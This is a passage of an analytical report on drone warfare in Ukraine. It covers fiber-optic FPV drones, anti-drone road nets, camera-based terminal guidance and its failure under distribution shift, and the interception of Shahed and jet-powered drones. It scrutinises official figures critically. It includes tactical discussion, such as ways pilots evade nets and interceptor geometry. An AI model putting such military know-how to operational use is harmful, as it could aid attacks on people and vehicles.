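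A longer spool is heavier, so the drone can carry less explosive or battery weight. Beskrestnov said in 2025 that the longer-range drones carried warheads of only 1.5 to 3 kg, enough to disable a car and injure the people in it. Some designers have instead given up range. *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV* (Mukhina, 2026) describes the F5, a drone small enough for several to fit in a rucksack, which flies 6 km on fiber with a 1 kg load.

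Trees can catch a drone's fiber-optic cable. In the overgrown parts of Russia's Kursk region, Russian pilots had to fly slowly to avoid snagging it, and Ukrainian soldiers spotted many of the drones and shot them down with shotguns. But trees also block radio signals, so Ukrainian drivers had considered forest roads fairly safe. Russian fiber-optic drones surprised them in the Serebryanske Forest in eastern Ukraine and disrupted supplies and troop rotations. Cable also builds up on the ground after flights. Around Pokrovsk, there was so much that it wrapped around vehicles' running gear and stopped some within 100 m.

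The cable made new tactics possible. A fiber-optic drone can fly down a stairwell or into a basement, where a radio drone loses its signal. It can also land beside a road, switch to low power and wait for a vehicle, which uses less battery than circling. The Institute for the Study of War reports that a Russian add-on lets drones wait like this for several weeks.

In November 2026 Russia was also expanding its use of fiber-optic cable on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). Fixed-wing drones can carry heavier charges than small quadcopters.

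### Shotguns and cages

A defender who can't jam a drone has to hit it or block it. One soldier told Molloy that it was nearly impossible to shoot down a small drone flying at 60 km/h with an assault rifle at 300 m, and that hunting shotguns were in great demand. A shotgun's spreading pellets make a hit more likely, but only at short range. If the gun is effective to about 40 m, the soldier has less than two and a half seconds to fire at a drone coming straight in at that speed. The Atlantic Council describes shotguns as a last resort.

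Crews also protect vehicles with cages, frames of metal bars or mesh that set off the drone's charge before it reaches the hull. Kostiuk and colleagues count improvised armor among the simple defenses that individual units invented, often faster than official procurement could supply anything. Each hit weakens a cage, and a pilot can defeat it by aiming at a gap or by following up with another drone.

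### Nets over the roads

By 2025 Russian drones had made it dangerous to supply the front. The area near the front where drones threatened any movement had been 500 m to 2 km deep in 2024 and was now at least 10 km deep. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said the Russians were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one of the last supply roads to Pokrovsk. Another said troops were walking up to 14 km to deliver supplies. In July 2025 Ukraine closed stretches of another highway to civilians, and officials began hanging nets over it.

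The nets form a roof and sides around the road. They entangle a drone or set off its charge away from the vehicle. They also make it harder for a pilot to aim and weaken the effect of dropped explosives, according to *Trucks were simply burning on the road* (2026), an article from ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency.

The State Special Transport Service, a military construction force, has installed most of the road nets. It netted 534 km of road in 2025, and the total had passed 2,200 km by mid-November 2026, according to UNN's *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026). The government had planned to net 4,000 km in 2026 alone. Even if that target included the 2025 nets, crews would have needed to net 40 km a day from mid-November to reach it.

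Nets have generally gone up more slowly than the announcements suggest. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine ramps up road protection from Russian drone attacks, defense minister says* (2026) reported a pace of 5 km a day in January and 12 km in February, with 20 km planned for March. But the February total, given on the 25th, was 125 km of new nets and 55 km of restored ones, or about 7 km a day. The pace in May was 8.5 km a day, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine protects over 1,170 km of logistics routes from FPV drone attacks* (2026). The average for the year up to mid-November works out at about 5 km a day.

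Installing the netting is slow because it is heavy construction within reach of enemy drones. ArmyInform describes soldiers driving metal piles into frozen ground, stretching the netting high up in winter winds and running for the trees when drones appear. They work around the clock while other teams guard them with jammers and guns. On a good day they cover 3 km. Work on two important routes in the Donetsk region advanced about 1 km a day in April 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine shields 1176 kilometers of supply routes from Russian drone attacks*.

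Near Pokrovsk, the construction company Autostrada installed nearly 500 m of netting a day with three kinds of crew. One put up the steel supports, another attached the wire and netting, and a third assembled large sections away from the traffic. There seem to be no published figures for workers or hours per kilometer.

Nets also need maintenance, which ArmyInform describes as neither complex nor expensive. Even so, restored sections made up almost a third of February's output. The service had netted roughly 690 km by the end of January, so it restored about 8% of the network in less than a month. At that rate, crews would have to restore more than 10 km of a 4,000 km network each day, more than they were building at the height of the program. Winter weather may have made February unusually bad, and restoring a net may take much less work than building one.

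A kilometer of netting in the Kherson region costs about $40,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front*. That is slightly more than the $35,000 price of a single Lancet, one of the larger Russian attack drones. That makes nets look cheap, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many vehicles they save. ArmyInform reports only that the nets have been highly effective and have caught "more than one" drone. A fair test would compare losses on the same road before and after netting, adjusting for traffic and the number of attacking drones.

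Pilots can get around nets without new technology. They can fly into a netted road through its open ends, junctions and holes from earlier hits, or land a drone near an exit and wait for the next truck. There seem to be no published counts of how often these tactics work. Russian pilots also attack places without nets. A captain told ArmyInform about a strike on people standing near a shop, and his company now covers bus stops with nets too.

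Some towns have put up nets before drones arrived in large numbers. NPR (2026) reported in March that Izium had netted city streets and the highway to the next town, although a doctor in Izium said it had not yet seen many drones. In October the Ukrainian government adopted a strategy that makes protecting roads from drones a national priority through 2028, according to Mukhina (2026).

### Radio drones are still in use

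Radio drones remain useful alongside fiber-optic ones. Schwennesen found in January 2026 that analog radio drones still dominated at the front because they were cheap and sent the pilot video with little delay. They are also lighter and more agile than fiber-optic drones, and they don't depend on a supply of glass fiber. Even in the National Guard, about 30% of drones fly without a cable, either by radio alone or with software that guides them after they lose the link.

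Russian crews use fiber-optic drones to destroy jammers and then send in other FPV drones. They also jam Ukrainian drones while attacking with fiber-optic ones, which their own jamming can't affect.

Jammers are therefore still worth having. If an army gave them up, the enemy could go back to the simplest radio drones, and Meduza notes that getting around jamming makes drones much more expensive. Ukraine is using jammers and nets together. In the Dnipropetrovsk region, crews hung 42 km of netting on supports 7 m high so that vehicles carrying jammers could drive underneath, according to UNN's *In Dnipropetrovsk region, 42 km of road were equipped*.

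## Drones that steer themselves after the radio link is lost

A drone with machine-vision guidance needs neither radio nor cable for the last part of its flight, because onboard software follows the target in the camera image. This makes jamming less effective in the phase where it used to work best. The adaptation cycle continues, because the software learns from examples and people have to keep supplying new ones as targets and conditions change.

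### How the software follows a target

With most current systems, a pilot flies the drone to the area by radio, finds a target on the video and marks it, and the software then takes over. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. One algorithm tracks the target as it moves through the picture, and another steers the drone toward it. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, finds the target's edges. The camera and the computer are both on the drone, so a jammer can't cut the connection between them.

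Some systems also recognize types of objects. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said his software had learned to recognize cars and motorcycles (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). When he marks a point during the approach, the software adjusts to the vehicle. Mex said he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 km away without the system.

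Jamming made self-steering attractive because an FPV drone's radio link is most likely to fail just before impact. Portable Russian jammers protect a zone of about 200–300 m around valuable equipment, according to CSIS. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module takes over for the last 400–500 m. At 60 km/h, a drone covers 500 m in half a minute and enters a 250 m jamming zone about 15 seconds before impact, when the module is already steering. The software also helps when a hill blocks the signal as the drone descends.

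Jamming still works earlier in the flight, when the pilot needs video to find the target. A jammer that blocks the video can stop the attack before the pilot has marked anything. Developers are also working on ways to fly through jamming. CSIS describes a mode in another common module that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is through a jammed area. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Smart weapons*, describes software that finds the drone's position without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored maps.

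### Hit rates with and without the software

According to CSIS, software that steers a drone over the last stretch raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so a crew needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These are estimates from people who make, buy or fly the drones, and CSIS did not test drones with and without the software side by side. CSIS also says the software makes success three to four times as likely, which fits its percentages only if the starting rate was about 20%. Forces News, a British military outlet, reports that the software can make a novice pilot four times as effective. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a Ukrainian official had predicted a hit rate of around 80% in July 2024, so the later estimates may partly repeat earlier hopes.

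The success rate also depends on which flights people count. Suppose jamming brings down 30 of 100 drones before the pilot can mark a target, and 75% of the others hit. The software's success rate is 75%, but only about 53% of all the drones hit.

Trials have been small. In the TFL-1 tests that RBC-Ukraine describes, all of the first ten launches hit, which is compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 70%.

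A larger trial took place in 2026, and LB.ua (2026) reported the results in September. Seven companies each had up to three attempts with a multirotor drone that could carry at least 2 kg. The drone had to fly 2 km, detect a moving target from more than 500 m away and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. The target was a lightly armored vehicle, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Brave1 is the government's program for new defense technology. A company passed if it hit the target at least twice, and six of the seven did.

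The test was useful because every company faced the same task, but a company could pass without a high hit rate. If every drone had a 60% chance of hitting on each attempt, six or more of the seven companies would pass in almost a quarter of such tests. A single scenario also can't show how the same drones would perform against a camouflaged vehicle or in fog.

The Ministry also says that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. The number could have risen because crews had far more of these drones, even if each was no more likely to hit.

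The software is cheap enough that the exact improvement in hit rate hardly affects the decision to buy it. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS, and UNITED24 Media gives a price of $448 for an FPV drone with the module installed. If $100 of that is the module, raising the hit rate from 15% to a little over 19% would pay for it. If the rate does rise to 75%, the cost of drones per hit falls from about $2,300 to about $600.

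### Fog, trees and decoys

Fog, rain, snow and darkness can all make camera guidance much less effective. Thermal cameras help at night but also perform worse in bad weather. In June 2026, a Ukrainian interceptor commander with the call sign Ramzes said in Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* that almost all Shaheds can get through in cloud, fog or rain. Even interceptors with a guidance system may not find them, he said.

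The background matters in clear weather too. An operator testing the Bumblebee V2 interceptor told Janes that its software had more trouble recognizing drones in front of trees than against blue sky. Vorobiov's unit had the same problem when Shaheds began flying lower.

CSIS says in its summary that AI software counters camouflage and decoys, but its chapter on target recognition lists them among the most pressing problems, because inflatable tanks and fake artillery positions confuse both software and people. Both could be true if the software works well against familiar tricks and badly against new ones.

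Even a drone that locks onto its target may not destroy it. Drone crews told CSIS that the software reliably gets a drone to a tank but not to the tank's weakest point. Euromaidan Press quoted a pilot who considered the technology unfinished and said it performed poorly against moving targets on uneven ground.

### The interceptor that automates "95%" of the work

In June 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced a system that automates 95% of the interception cycle, from launching the interceptor to destroying a Shahed (*Next-generation interceptors*). The system had already passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. DroneXL (2026) identified the maker as MaXon Systems, a Kyiv startup, and gave a price of about $3,500 per interceptor.

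The operator presses one button to launch the interceptor, which climbs to a set height and waits. The operator then watches a radar display, selects a Shahed and presses another button. The interceptor flies to the target, recognizes it with its own camera and steers into it.

The remaining 5% is mainly the human decision to attack a particular target. DroneXL reports that the system can't launch on its own and takes over only after an operator has selected a target and authorized the attack. The operator can also cancel before impact, according to razomua.media's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself*. The Ministry does not explain how it calculated the 95%, and a decision is hard to express as a percentage. DroneXL also reports "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions" in the Kharkiv test, with pilots making minor corrections, so people may still have done some of the flying.

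The 95% covers only operating the interceptor, not redesigning it. MaXon's interceptor reaches 300 km/h in short bursts, while Russia's newer jet-powered drones fly at 400 to 500 km/h, so it cannot chase them down however well it steers. The company's engineers are developing a faster version. The software for the final approach comes from a Dutch company that MaXon would not name, so Ukraine may depend on a foreign supplier to change it, as it did with Excalibur.

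Marc Lange, a defense-technology commentator who says he tests such systems critically, wrote in late October that most interceptor demonstrations bring down few target drones or none, partly because the recognition software is very hard to train (Lange, 2026). He gives no counts, but the Ministry's announcement also omits how many of MaXon's interceptors missed.

### Why recognition gets worse when conditions change

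A recognition model learns from labeled examples, and its accuracy in testing applies only to conditions like those in the examples. Researchers call a change in these conditions distribution shift, and the model usually makes more mistakes when it happens. New vehicles, snow, a different camera or a net thrown over a tank can all cause it.

A volunteer team that later became the Avengers group in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had trained models to spot Russian vehicles in footage from fixed cameras along major roads. The models became less useful in 2022, when Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine and their vehicles stopped moving freely along most of those roads. The team switched to drone footage, which showed the same vehicles at different sizes and from new angles.

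In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) measured a shift of this kind in software that detects drones by sound. They used nine-second recordings from Zvook, a Ukrainian company that makes acoustic sensors. They trained their models on recordings from field tests away from the fighting, then checked them on winter recordings from both combat zones and field tests. The final check used spring recordings made only in combat zones, at locations that were new to the models.

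The main score, F1, combines precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, which is the share of drones that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Model | F1 in winter | F1 in spring | Small drones found in spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 91% | 50% | 35% |
| Zvook's existing model | 96% | 69% | 60% |
| Best combination of new methods | 97% | 81% | 70% |
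| The same, with ten times as many drone recordings | 98% | 82% | 74% |

The plain model found 84% of small drones in winter and 35% in spring. Its alarms were still right 89% of the time, so it failed mostly by missing drones. Someone relying on it would have noticed few extra false alarms and might not have realized anything was wrong.

The drones sounded almost the same in the winter and spring recordings, and most of the change was in the noise around them. Vilhurin and colleagues measured how far the two sets formed separate groups, on a scale from 0 (completely mixed) to 1 (cleanly separated). The drone recordings scored below 0.01, while the background noise from the frontline microphones scored between 0.26 and 0.39. The season may not be the only reason for the change, because the locations changed too. The team had also used the winter recordings to tune its models, which probably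 made the models' winter scores look slightly better than they should.

Improving the methods helped much more than adding recordings. Mixing extra background noise into the training clips raised the spring score from 60% to 76% but lowered the winter score from 96% to 83%. An engineer with only the winter results would have rejected the change. Using ten times as many drone recordings raised the best score by just one point. The added recordings came from the same kind of field test as the earlier ones, so the experiment does not show how much new recordings from the spring front would have helped.

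These losses required no deception by the enemy. An opponent who knows how the software works can create a shift on purpose, for example by imitating other sounds, which Vilhurin and colleagues mention as a danger.

### Who keeps the models up to date

Soldiers' drones and sensors record the footage. Most of the material in Avengers Labs, the Ministry's platform for training AI models, comes from Delta, the army's system for sharing battlefield information. People then label what each picture shows. CSIS reports that the Ministry did not have enough staff for this, so volunteers and private companies helped. The Avengers team wrote common rules for labeling and built models that suggest labels to the analysts.

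Avengers Labs now has 5 million labeled frames. The hours this took don't seem to have been published, but at 30 seconds a frame it would be about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 20 people. Software that suggests labels would shorten this, though difficult images would take longer.

The team tests models on a separate set of images, none taken from the training footage. For a particular tank, that set includes other paint colors and examples under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. Approved companies can train their own models inside the platform without removing the sensitive footage. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera and flying height. The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. The small models also run on cheap onboard chips, but somebody has to keep each one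 up to date.

A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on aerial targets. It runs on software from the American company Palantir, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says service members collected its data. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to its daylight and thermal images, taken in different weather and at different times of day. In September 2026, Ukraine also opened Avengers data to British companies, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026).

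These programs have not made recognition reliable. The Ministry says that Avengers Labs detects 70% of the enemy equipment in its video streams. That may greatly help analysts who have too much video to watch, but missing the other 30% would be a serious weakness in a drone that had to find targets by itself.

The last step is to install the new model across the whole force. Zvook needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, according to CSIS, and then updates all its sensors remotely. UNITED24 Media reports that updating a TFL-1 module takes minutes. If someone had to update each drone separately, at five minutes each, 200,000 drones, roughly a month's supply for Ukraine in 2025, would take almost 17,000 hours. But crews use up FPV drones so quickly that a factory can install the new version in the next batch, which leaves only the drones in storage to update.

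ZIR System, a Ukrainian maker of recognition kits, told CSIS that fitting the software to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month because each new design requires manual adjustment.

### Less radio work, more data work

Trench Art, an online publication on the war, argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem, first for FPV drones in 2025 and then for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. There is a good case for this. One jammer can protect everything within its range, while each vehicle needs its own camouflage. Guidance software is also easier to replace than hardware such as fiber-optic spools, because companies can simply copy the file for a new model.

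But people may have just as much work to do even when jamming causes fewer failures. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported in June that Russia and Ukraine had both had difficulty developing and using drones with machine learning. Autonomous drones are also pushing developers of counter-drone systems to combine several kinds of sensor, according to Shephard's *Armed forces race to keep counter-UAS defences up to date*. Radio detectors can't find a drone that sends no radio signal, so defenders rely more on radar, cameras and microphones. These sensors often use recognition models too, and Zvook's recordings show that the defender's models also need retraining.

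The amount of data work depends on how much the software has to do. If a pilot chooses the target, the pilot does the hardest part of the recognition, and a simple tracker may be able to follow a vehicle that was in none of its training images. A drone that searches for its own targets needs a model that can cope with the latest camouflage and decoys. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wants computer vision and AI on every front-line drone, but says people will still choose the targets.

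Nobody seems to have published a figure for how long a recognition model takes to lose half its effectiveness against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a new model stays useful for longer than a new radio band.

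## Shahed drones and the interceptors built to catch them

Recognition software can keep an interceptor pointed at a Shahed, but the interceptor also has to be fast enough to reach it. Russia has used Shaheds against power plants, factories and cities far behind the front since autumn 2022. By spring 2026 Ukraine was stopping more than nine in ten, many of them with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Russia then switched much of its production to jet-powered versions, and about twice as many drones got through in August as in May. It took Ukraine until December to stop four out of five of the jet-powered drones.

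Nearly all the figures on Shahed drones and the interceptors used against them come from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to report high interception rates to a frightened public and to stress failures when asking allies for missiles.

### Missiles, machine guns and altitude

Russia first imported Shaheds from Iran and then built its own version, the Geran-2, in Tatarstan, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. The Geran-2 has a top speed of about 185 km/h, so an air-defense missile can easily catch it. But Ukraine could not afford to fire a missile at every drone, because a missile can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars while a Geran-2 costs roughly $50,000, based on the price comparison in Quwa's *Russia's Jet Loitering Munition Output Has Overtaken Its Piston Inventory*.

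The drones also flew low, where the curve of the earth hides them from radar. Over flat ground, a powerful radar on a 10 m mast can detect a drone flying at 4,000 m from about 270 km away, but one flying at 50 m from only about 40 km. More drones could therefore reach a target at once than the local defenses could handle. In RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, Jack Watling describes how 75 Gerans in succession overwhelmed a Patriot, an American air-defense system. The defenders shot down 73, but the Patriot was still damaged.

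Ukraine responded by setting up a dense network of cheap microphones and teams of spotters to detect the drones, and put all their reports on one digital map. Gun teams with searchlights and heavy machine guns then drove to a drone's expected path. This worked at first, but it took about 50,000 people, by Watling's estimate. Russia launched about 13,300 long-range drones in 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace, or 36 a day. If the gun teams were at full strength that year, Ukraine was using well over a thousand people for each drone launched on an average day.

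Russia then sent the drones higher, at up to 13,000 feet (about 4,000 m), where the machine guns couldn't reach them.

### Jamming and better electronics

Ukraine also jams Shaheds, and its air force counts jammed drones together with those it shoots down. During 2025, Russia made the drones harder to jam. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, points to 16-element navigation antennas, which Russia also uses to protect its guided bombs. More of the drones also carried cameras and radio modems, so an operator could watch the flight and steer around defenses. Zaichenko, a Ukrainian air-defense commander, writes in *Evolution of threat* that Russia also tested backup communication and navigation methods, and launched from more sites so that drones could arrive from several directions at once.

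The share of drones getting through rose from about 3% in January and February 2025 to 19% in October. Anokhin calls these drones "hits", but in every month of his table the hits equal launches minus interceptions, so they include any drone that Ukraine did not report stopping, wherever it came down. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, similarly reports that Ukraine stopped 80% of the drones in October, its worst result since the beginning of 2024.

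Better electronics probably explain only part of the increase. Russia launched twice as many drones in October as in January, and it aimed many of them at cities near the front, where defenders had less time to react. In Anokhin's data, 40–50% of the drones got through on some days when Russia launched 100 to 200, compared with only about 5% of the 519 launched on the night of 26–27 December. Large raids tend to fly deeper into Ukraine and pass more defenders on the way, so a change in targets can raise or lower the overall share that gets through without any change in the drones.

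The cameras also increased the number of people Russia needed. A drone that follows a programmed route needs nobody after launch, but a live camera requires a trained operator and special equipment. Anokhin suggests this may be one reason launches stopped growing in the second half of 2025.

### Cheap interceptor drones

In summer 2024 Ukrainian crews showed that FPV drones could bring down slow Russian reconnaissance drones. The FPVs could not climb fast enough to catch Gerans reliably, so Britain and Ukraine developed a purpose-built interceptor, the Octopus, which uses image recognition to steer itself at the end of its flight. They tested and refined it in the summer and autumn of 2024, and factories had the capacity to build it from February 2025. According to Watling, legal and bureaucratic problems over intellectual property delayed production until autumn 2025.

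Ukrainian companies built other models, including the Sting, which costs about $2,300. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) reports that Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptors in 2025, that they succeed more than 60% of the time, and that downing a Shahed with one costs less than 4% of what it costs with a Western missile.

The 60% cannot apply to all 100,000 interceptors, because they would then have destroyed 60,000 drones, more than the about 54,500 long-range drones that Russia launched that year. Beskrestnov, the radio specialist, told Kyiv Post that interceptors were stopping only about 10% of Shaheds in the winter. Many of the 100,000 must have gone after smaller drones, stayed in storage or never got close to a target.

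If each interception attempt has a 60% chance of success, three independent attempts would stop 94% of the drones. Ukraine can make several attempts because Gerans cross hundreds of kilometers of its territory, where crews along the route thin out each wave. Watling warns that the Baltic states may not have enough depth to do the same.

By June 2026, Beskrestnov put interceptors' share of the Shaheds stopped at around 50%. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) supports this estimate, crediting interceptors with more than 3,500 drones in May, about half of the roughly 6,900 long-range drones Ukraine reported stopping that month. Kyiv Post gives the same number but attributes it to air defense as a whole, which would leave thousands of reported interceptions unexplained. The defense minister's claim of 33,000 interceptor kills in March covers drones of every type, and most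 must have been small ones, because Russia was launching only several thousand long-range drones a month.

In May 2026 Russia launched 7,503 long-range drones, then the most in any month of the war. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation calculates that Ukraine stopped 91.5% of them, while Kyiv Independent says interception peaked at around 95%. At those rates, between about 375 and 640 drones got through that month. By then the interceptors had worked well enough for US bases in the Persian Gulf to call in Ukrainian specialists.

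Ukraine still needed gun teams after it had interceptors. Watling reported in 2025 that Russia had returned to flying low, partly because of the interceptors and partly because Ukraine had reduced its gun teams. Low-flying drones are harder to intercept because radar has trouble distinguishing them from the ground behind them, and the radars supporting the crew may lose their connection. The machine guns had kept the Gerans high even when they hit few, much as jammers still keep the enemy from using the simplest radio drones. When Ukraine cut back the guns, Russia could fly low again without changing the aircraft.

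### Why a slow interceptor has to start ahead

Suppose an interceptor flying at 300 km/h chases a Shahed that is 5 km ahead and flying away at 185 km/h. The gap closes at 115 km/h, so the interceptor catches up in 2.6 minutes, after flying 13 km. If the target is a jet drone flying at 500 km/h, the gap grows by more than 3 km every minute. A slower interceptor cannot catch its target from behind and has to meet it from ahead.

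The interceptor can't start just anywhere ahead, either. Draw a line from the target to the interceptor and measure the angle between that line and the target's course. If the target is faster and flies straight, the interceptor can reach it only when

sin(angle) ≤ interceptor speed ÷ target speed

A 300 km/h interceptor can catch a 500 km/h jet only if the crew launches it from inside a wedge that extends about 37 degrees to each side of the jet's course. Against a 185 km/h target, the crew can launch from any direction as long as the interceptor's battery lasts.

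A faster target also leaves the crew less time to respond. Suppose a crew detects each drone 20 km away, flying straight toward them, and needs 90 seconds to identify it and get an interceptor up to the right height.

| | Target at 185 km/h | Target at 500 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left after 90 seconds | 15.4 km | 7.5 km |
| Where the interceptor meets it | 9.5 km from the crew | 2.8 km from the crew |
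| Time available before it passes the crew | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| If the crew takes 2.5 minutes instead | Still 12 km away | Already past and impossible to catch |

The crew also protects a narrower strip of country against jets. After the same 90-second delay, it can reach a jet whose course passes up to 5.6 km to either side. It can reach the slower drone at up to 25 km to either side, assuming the battery lasts five minutes at full speed. Ukraine would therefore need more than four times as many crews to cover the same width against jets.

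A faster interceptor helps a lot even if it is still slower than the jet. With a 450 km/h interceptor, the crew could reach jets up to 15.5 km to either side, almost three times as far as with a 300 km/h one. So it makes sense that Ukraine's Defense Ministry backed a grant program for interceptors that could fly at 450 km/h or faster.

Meeting a target head-on is also harder for the camera. If the software recognizes a drone at 500 m, the interceptor has about 16 seconds to steer in the tail chase against the Shahed, but just over two seconds when flying head-on at a 500 km/h jet. Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Reactive Drones, told Euromaidan Press that tracking and final guidance both reach technical limits at jet speeds, so faster interceptors alone won't be enough.

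### Russia switches to jets

Russia's first jet-powered Shahed, the Geran-3, was too slow to escape Ukraine's interceptor drones. It flew at up to about 300 km/h, and Militarnyi's *Interceptor Drones Already Shooting Down Jet-Powered Drones* reported in May 2026 that Ukraine's known interceptors could reach 340 km/h. The Geran-3 also used the Geran-2's airframe, which was too weak for high speeds and sharp turns.

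Russian engineers designed a new, stronger airframe for the Geran-4. Chomsky's *Ukraine's defence intelligence details Russia's new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone* reports the findings of Ukrainian military intelligence, which calls the drone a countermeasure to interceptors. It can reach 500 km/h and turn at 300–400 km/h, but it uses the same control electronics as earlier models. Russia was ready to mass-produce the Geran-4 by January 2026 and first used it in combat in May. The Geran-5, which looks more like a cruise missile, can reach 600 km/h. Both drones often fly below their top speeds.

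Ukrainian air defenses recorded about 180 jet drones in all of 2025. Russia launched about 350 in June 2026, about 1,500 in July and at least 2,500 in August. By then, Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was producing about 3,000 jet drones a month, more than its output of Geran-2s.

Jets made up about 56% of the long-range drones in August, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) report *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026*. In mid-August, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that propeller drones were still more numerous. Both could be right if jets moved ahead in the second half of the month.

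Ukraine's overall interception rate fell from about 92% in June to 87% in July, according to Quwa. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman quoted by ISW put the August rate at 90–95% for propeller drones and around 60% for jet drones, and said Russia had launched over 2,800 jet drones that month. But the Defense Ministry's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* lists only 1,460 intercepted jet-powered Shaheds, or 52% of 2,800.

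By the spokesman's rates, about 1,300 drones got through in August, compared with 640 in May, even though Russia launched a third fewer in August. Russia began attacking Kyiv by day as well as by night. Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) describes shops closing several times a day for air-raid alerts.

Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jets. There were plenty of warnings. Watling described Russian experiments with jets in 2025, and on 4 June 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief said publicly that Russia planned to raise the jets' share to 50%. An engineer on one of the interceptor programs told the Kyiv Independent in August that Russia's slow introduction of jets had given designers time to prepare, and that his team already had prototypes fast enough to engage them. But Ukraine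 was not mass-producing those interceptors when the jets arrived in large numbers.

### Ukraine's new interceptors

A faster interceptor needs other design changes besides a stronger motor. *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that General Cherry was developing a version of its Bullet interceptor to reach about 450 km/h, and had to change the frame and use more heat-resistant materials. Grim Tech was working on a jet interceptor for speeds of 500 to 700 km/h and hoped to present it by the end of October. BlueBird Tech said its research and development cycles usually take weeks, but its interceptor was still at an early stage in September.

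The first jet-powered interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, officially entered Ukrainian service on 21 August. By the end of the month, Ukraine had four interceptors designed to stop jet drones in field tests. Quwa reports that the four had already completed them, but a month later the head of the president's office, Kyrylo Budanov, said the new interceptors were still in combat trials. He said in NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) that the remaining challenge was mass production.

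Successes followed in the autumn. Safronov (2026), in *1020th Brigade's Jet Drone Shoots Down Geran-5 at 430 km/h*, reported the downing of a Geran-5 in October. In November the makers of a German-Ukrainian interceptor said it had also shot down a jet-powered drone, according to Euronews' *German-Ukrainian interceptor shoots down Russian jet-powered drone, company says* (2026). These reports show that the designs can work, but not how often the interceptors miss.

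Nationwide interception rates also improved. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives figures from Ukraine's president for September and from its new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, for early December. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) covers October. For November, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) totals the air force's daily reports, and *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (h.ua, 2026) gives the military's count for one week.

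| Period in 2026 | Jets launched | Share of jets stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Over 2,800 | 52–60% | ISW and Ukraine's Defense Ministry |
| September | 2,730 | 55% | Fenbert |
| October | Not given | About two-thirds | Katola |
| November | 2,809 | 73% | Owl Insight |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | h.ua |
| Early December | Not given | At least 80% | Fenbert |

The trend in interception rates is clearer than any single figure. In late October, Ukraine's military said it was intercepting nearly 60% of Geran-4s (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*). On the same day, Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported rates of around 80% for some units, despite new limits on American satellite services. A unit may count only the drones it had a chance to attack,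 while the national figure includes those that nobody reached. Rates also vary widely between raids. Ukraine stopped 84% of the jet drones in one 12-hour period on 30 September, while the average for the month was 55%.

The November figures also have problems. The 1,126 jets in the last full week equal 40% of Owl Insight's total for the month. Russia may have launched far more jets late in November than earlier in the month, or the monthly total may leave out some daytime raids. Owl Insight also lists 194 missiles shot down out of 159 launched, so at least one of those two numbers is wrong.

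Officials give different interception rates even for ordinary propeller drones. Drapatyi said Ukraine stops 95–100% of them, depending on the weather, while the rate in the weekly count is 91% for propeller drones and decoys together. In September the president gave an average of 70% for standard drones in large raids.

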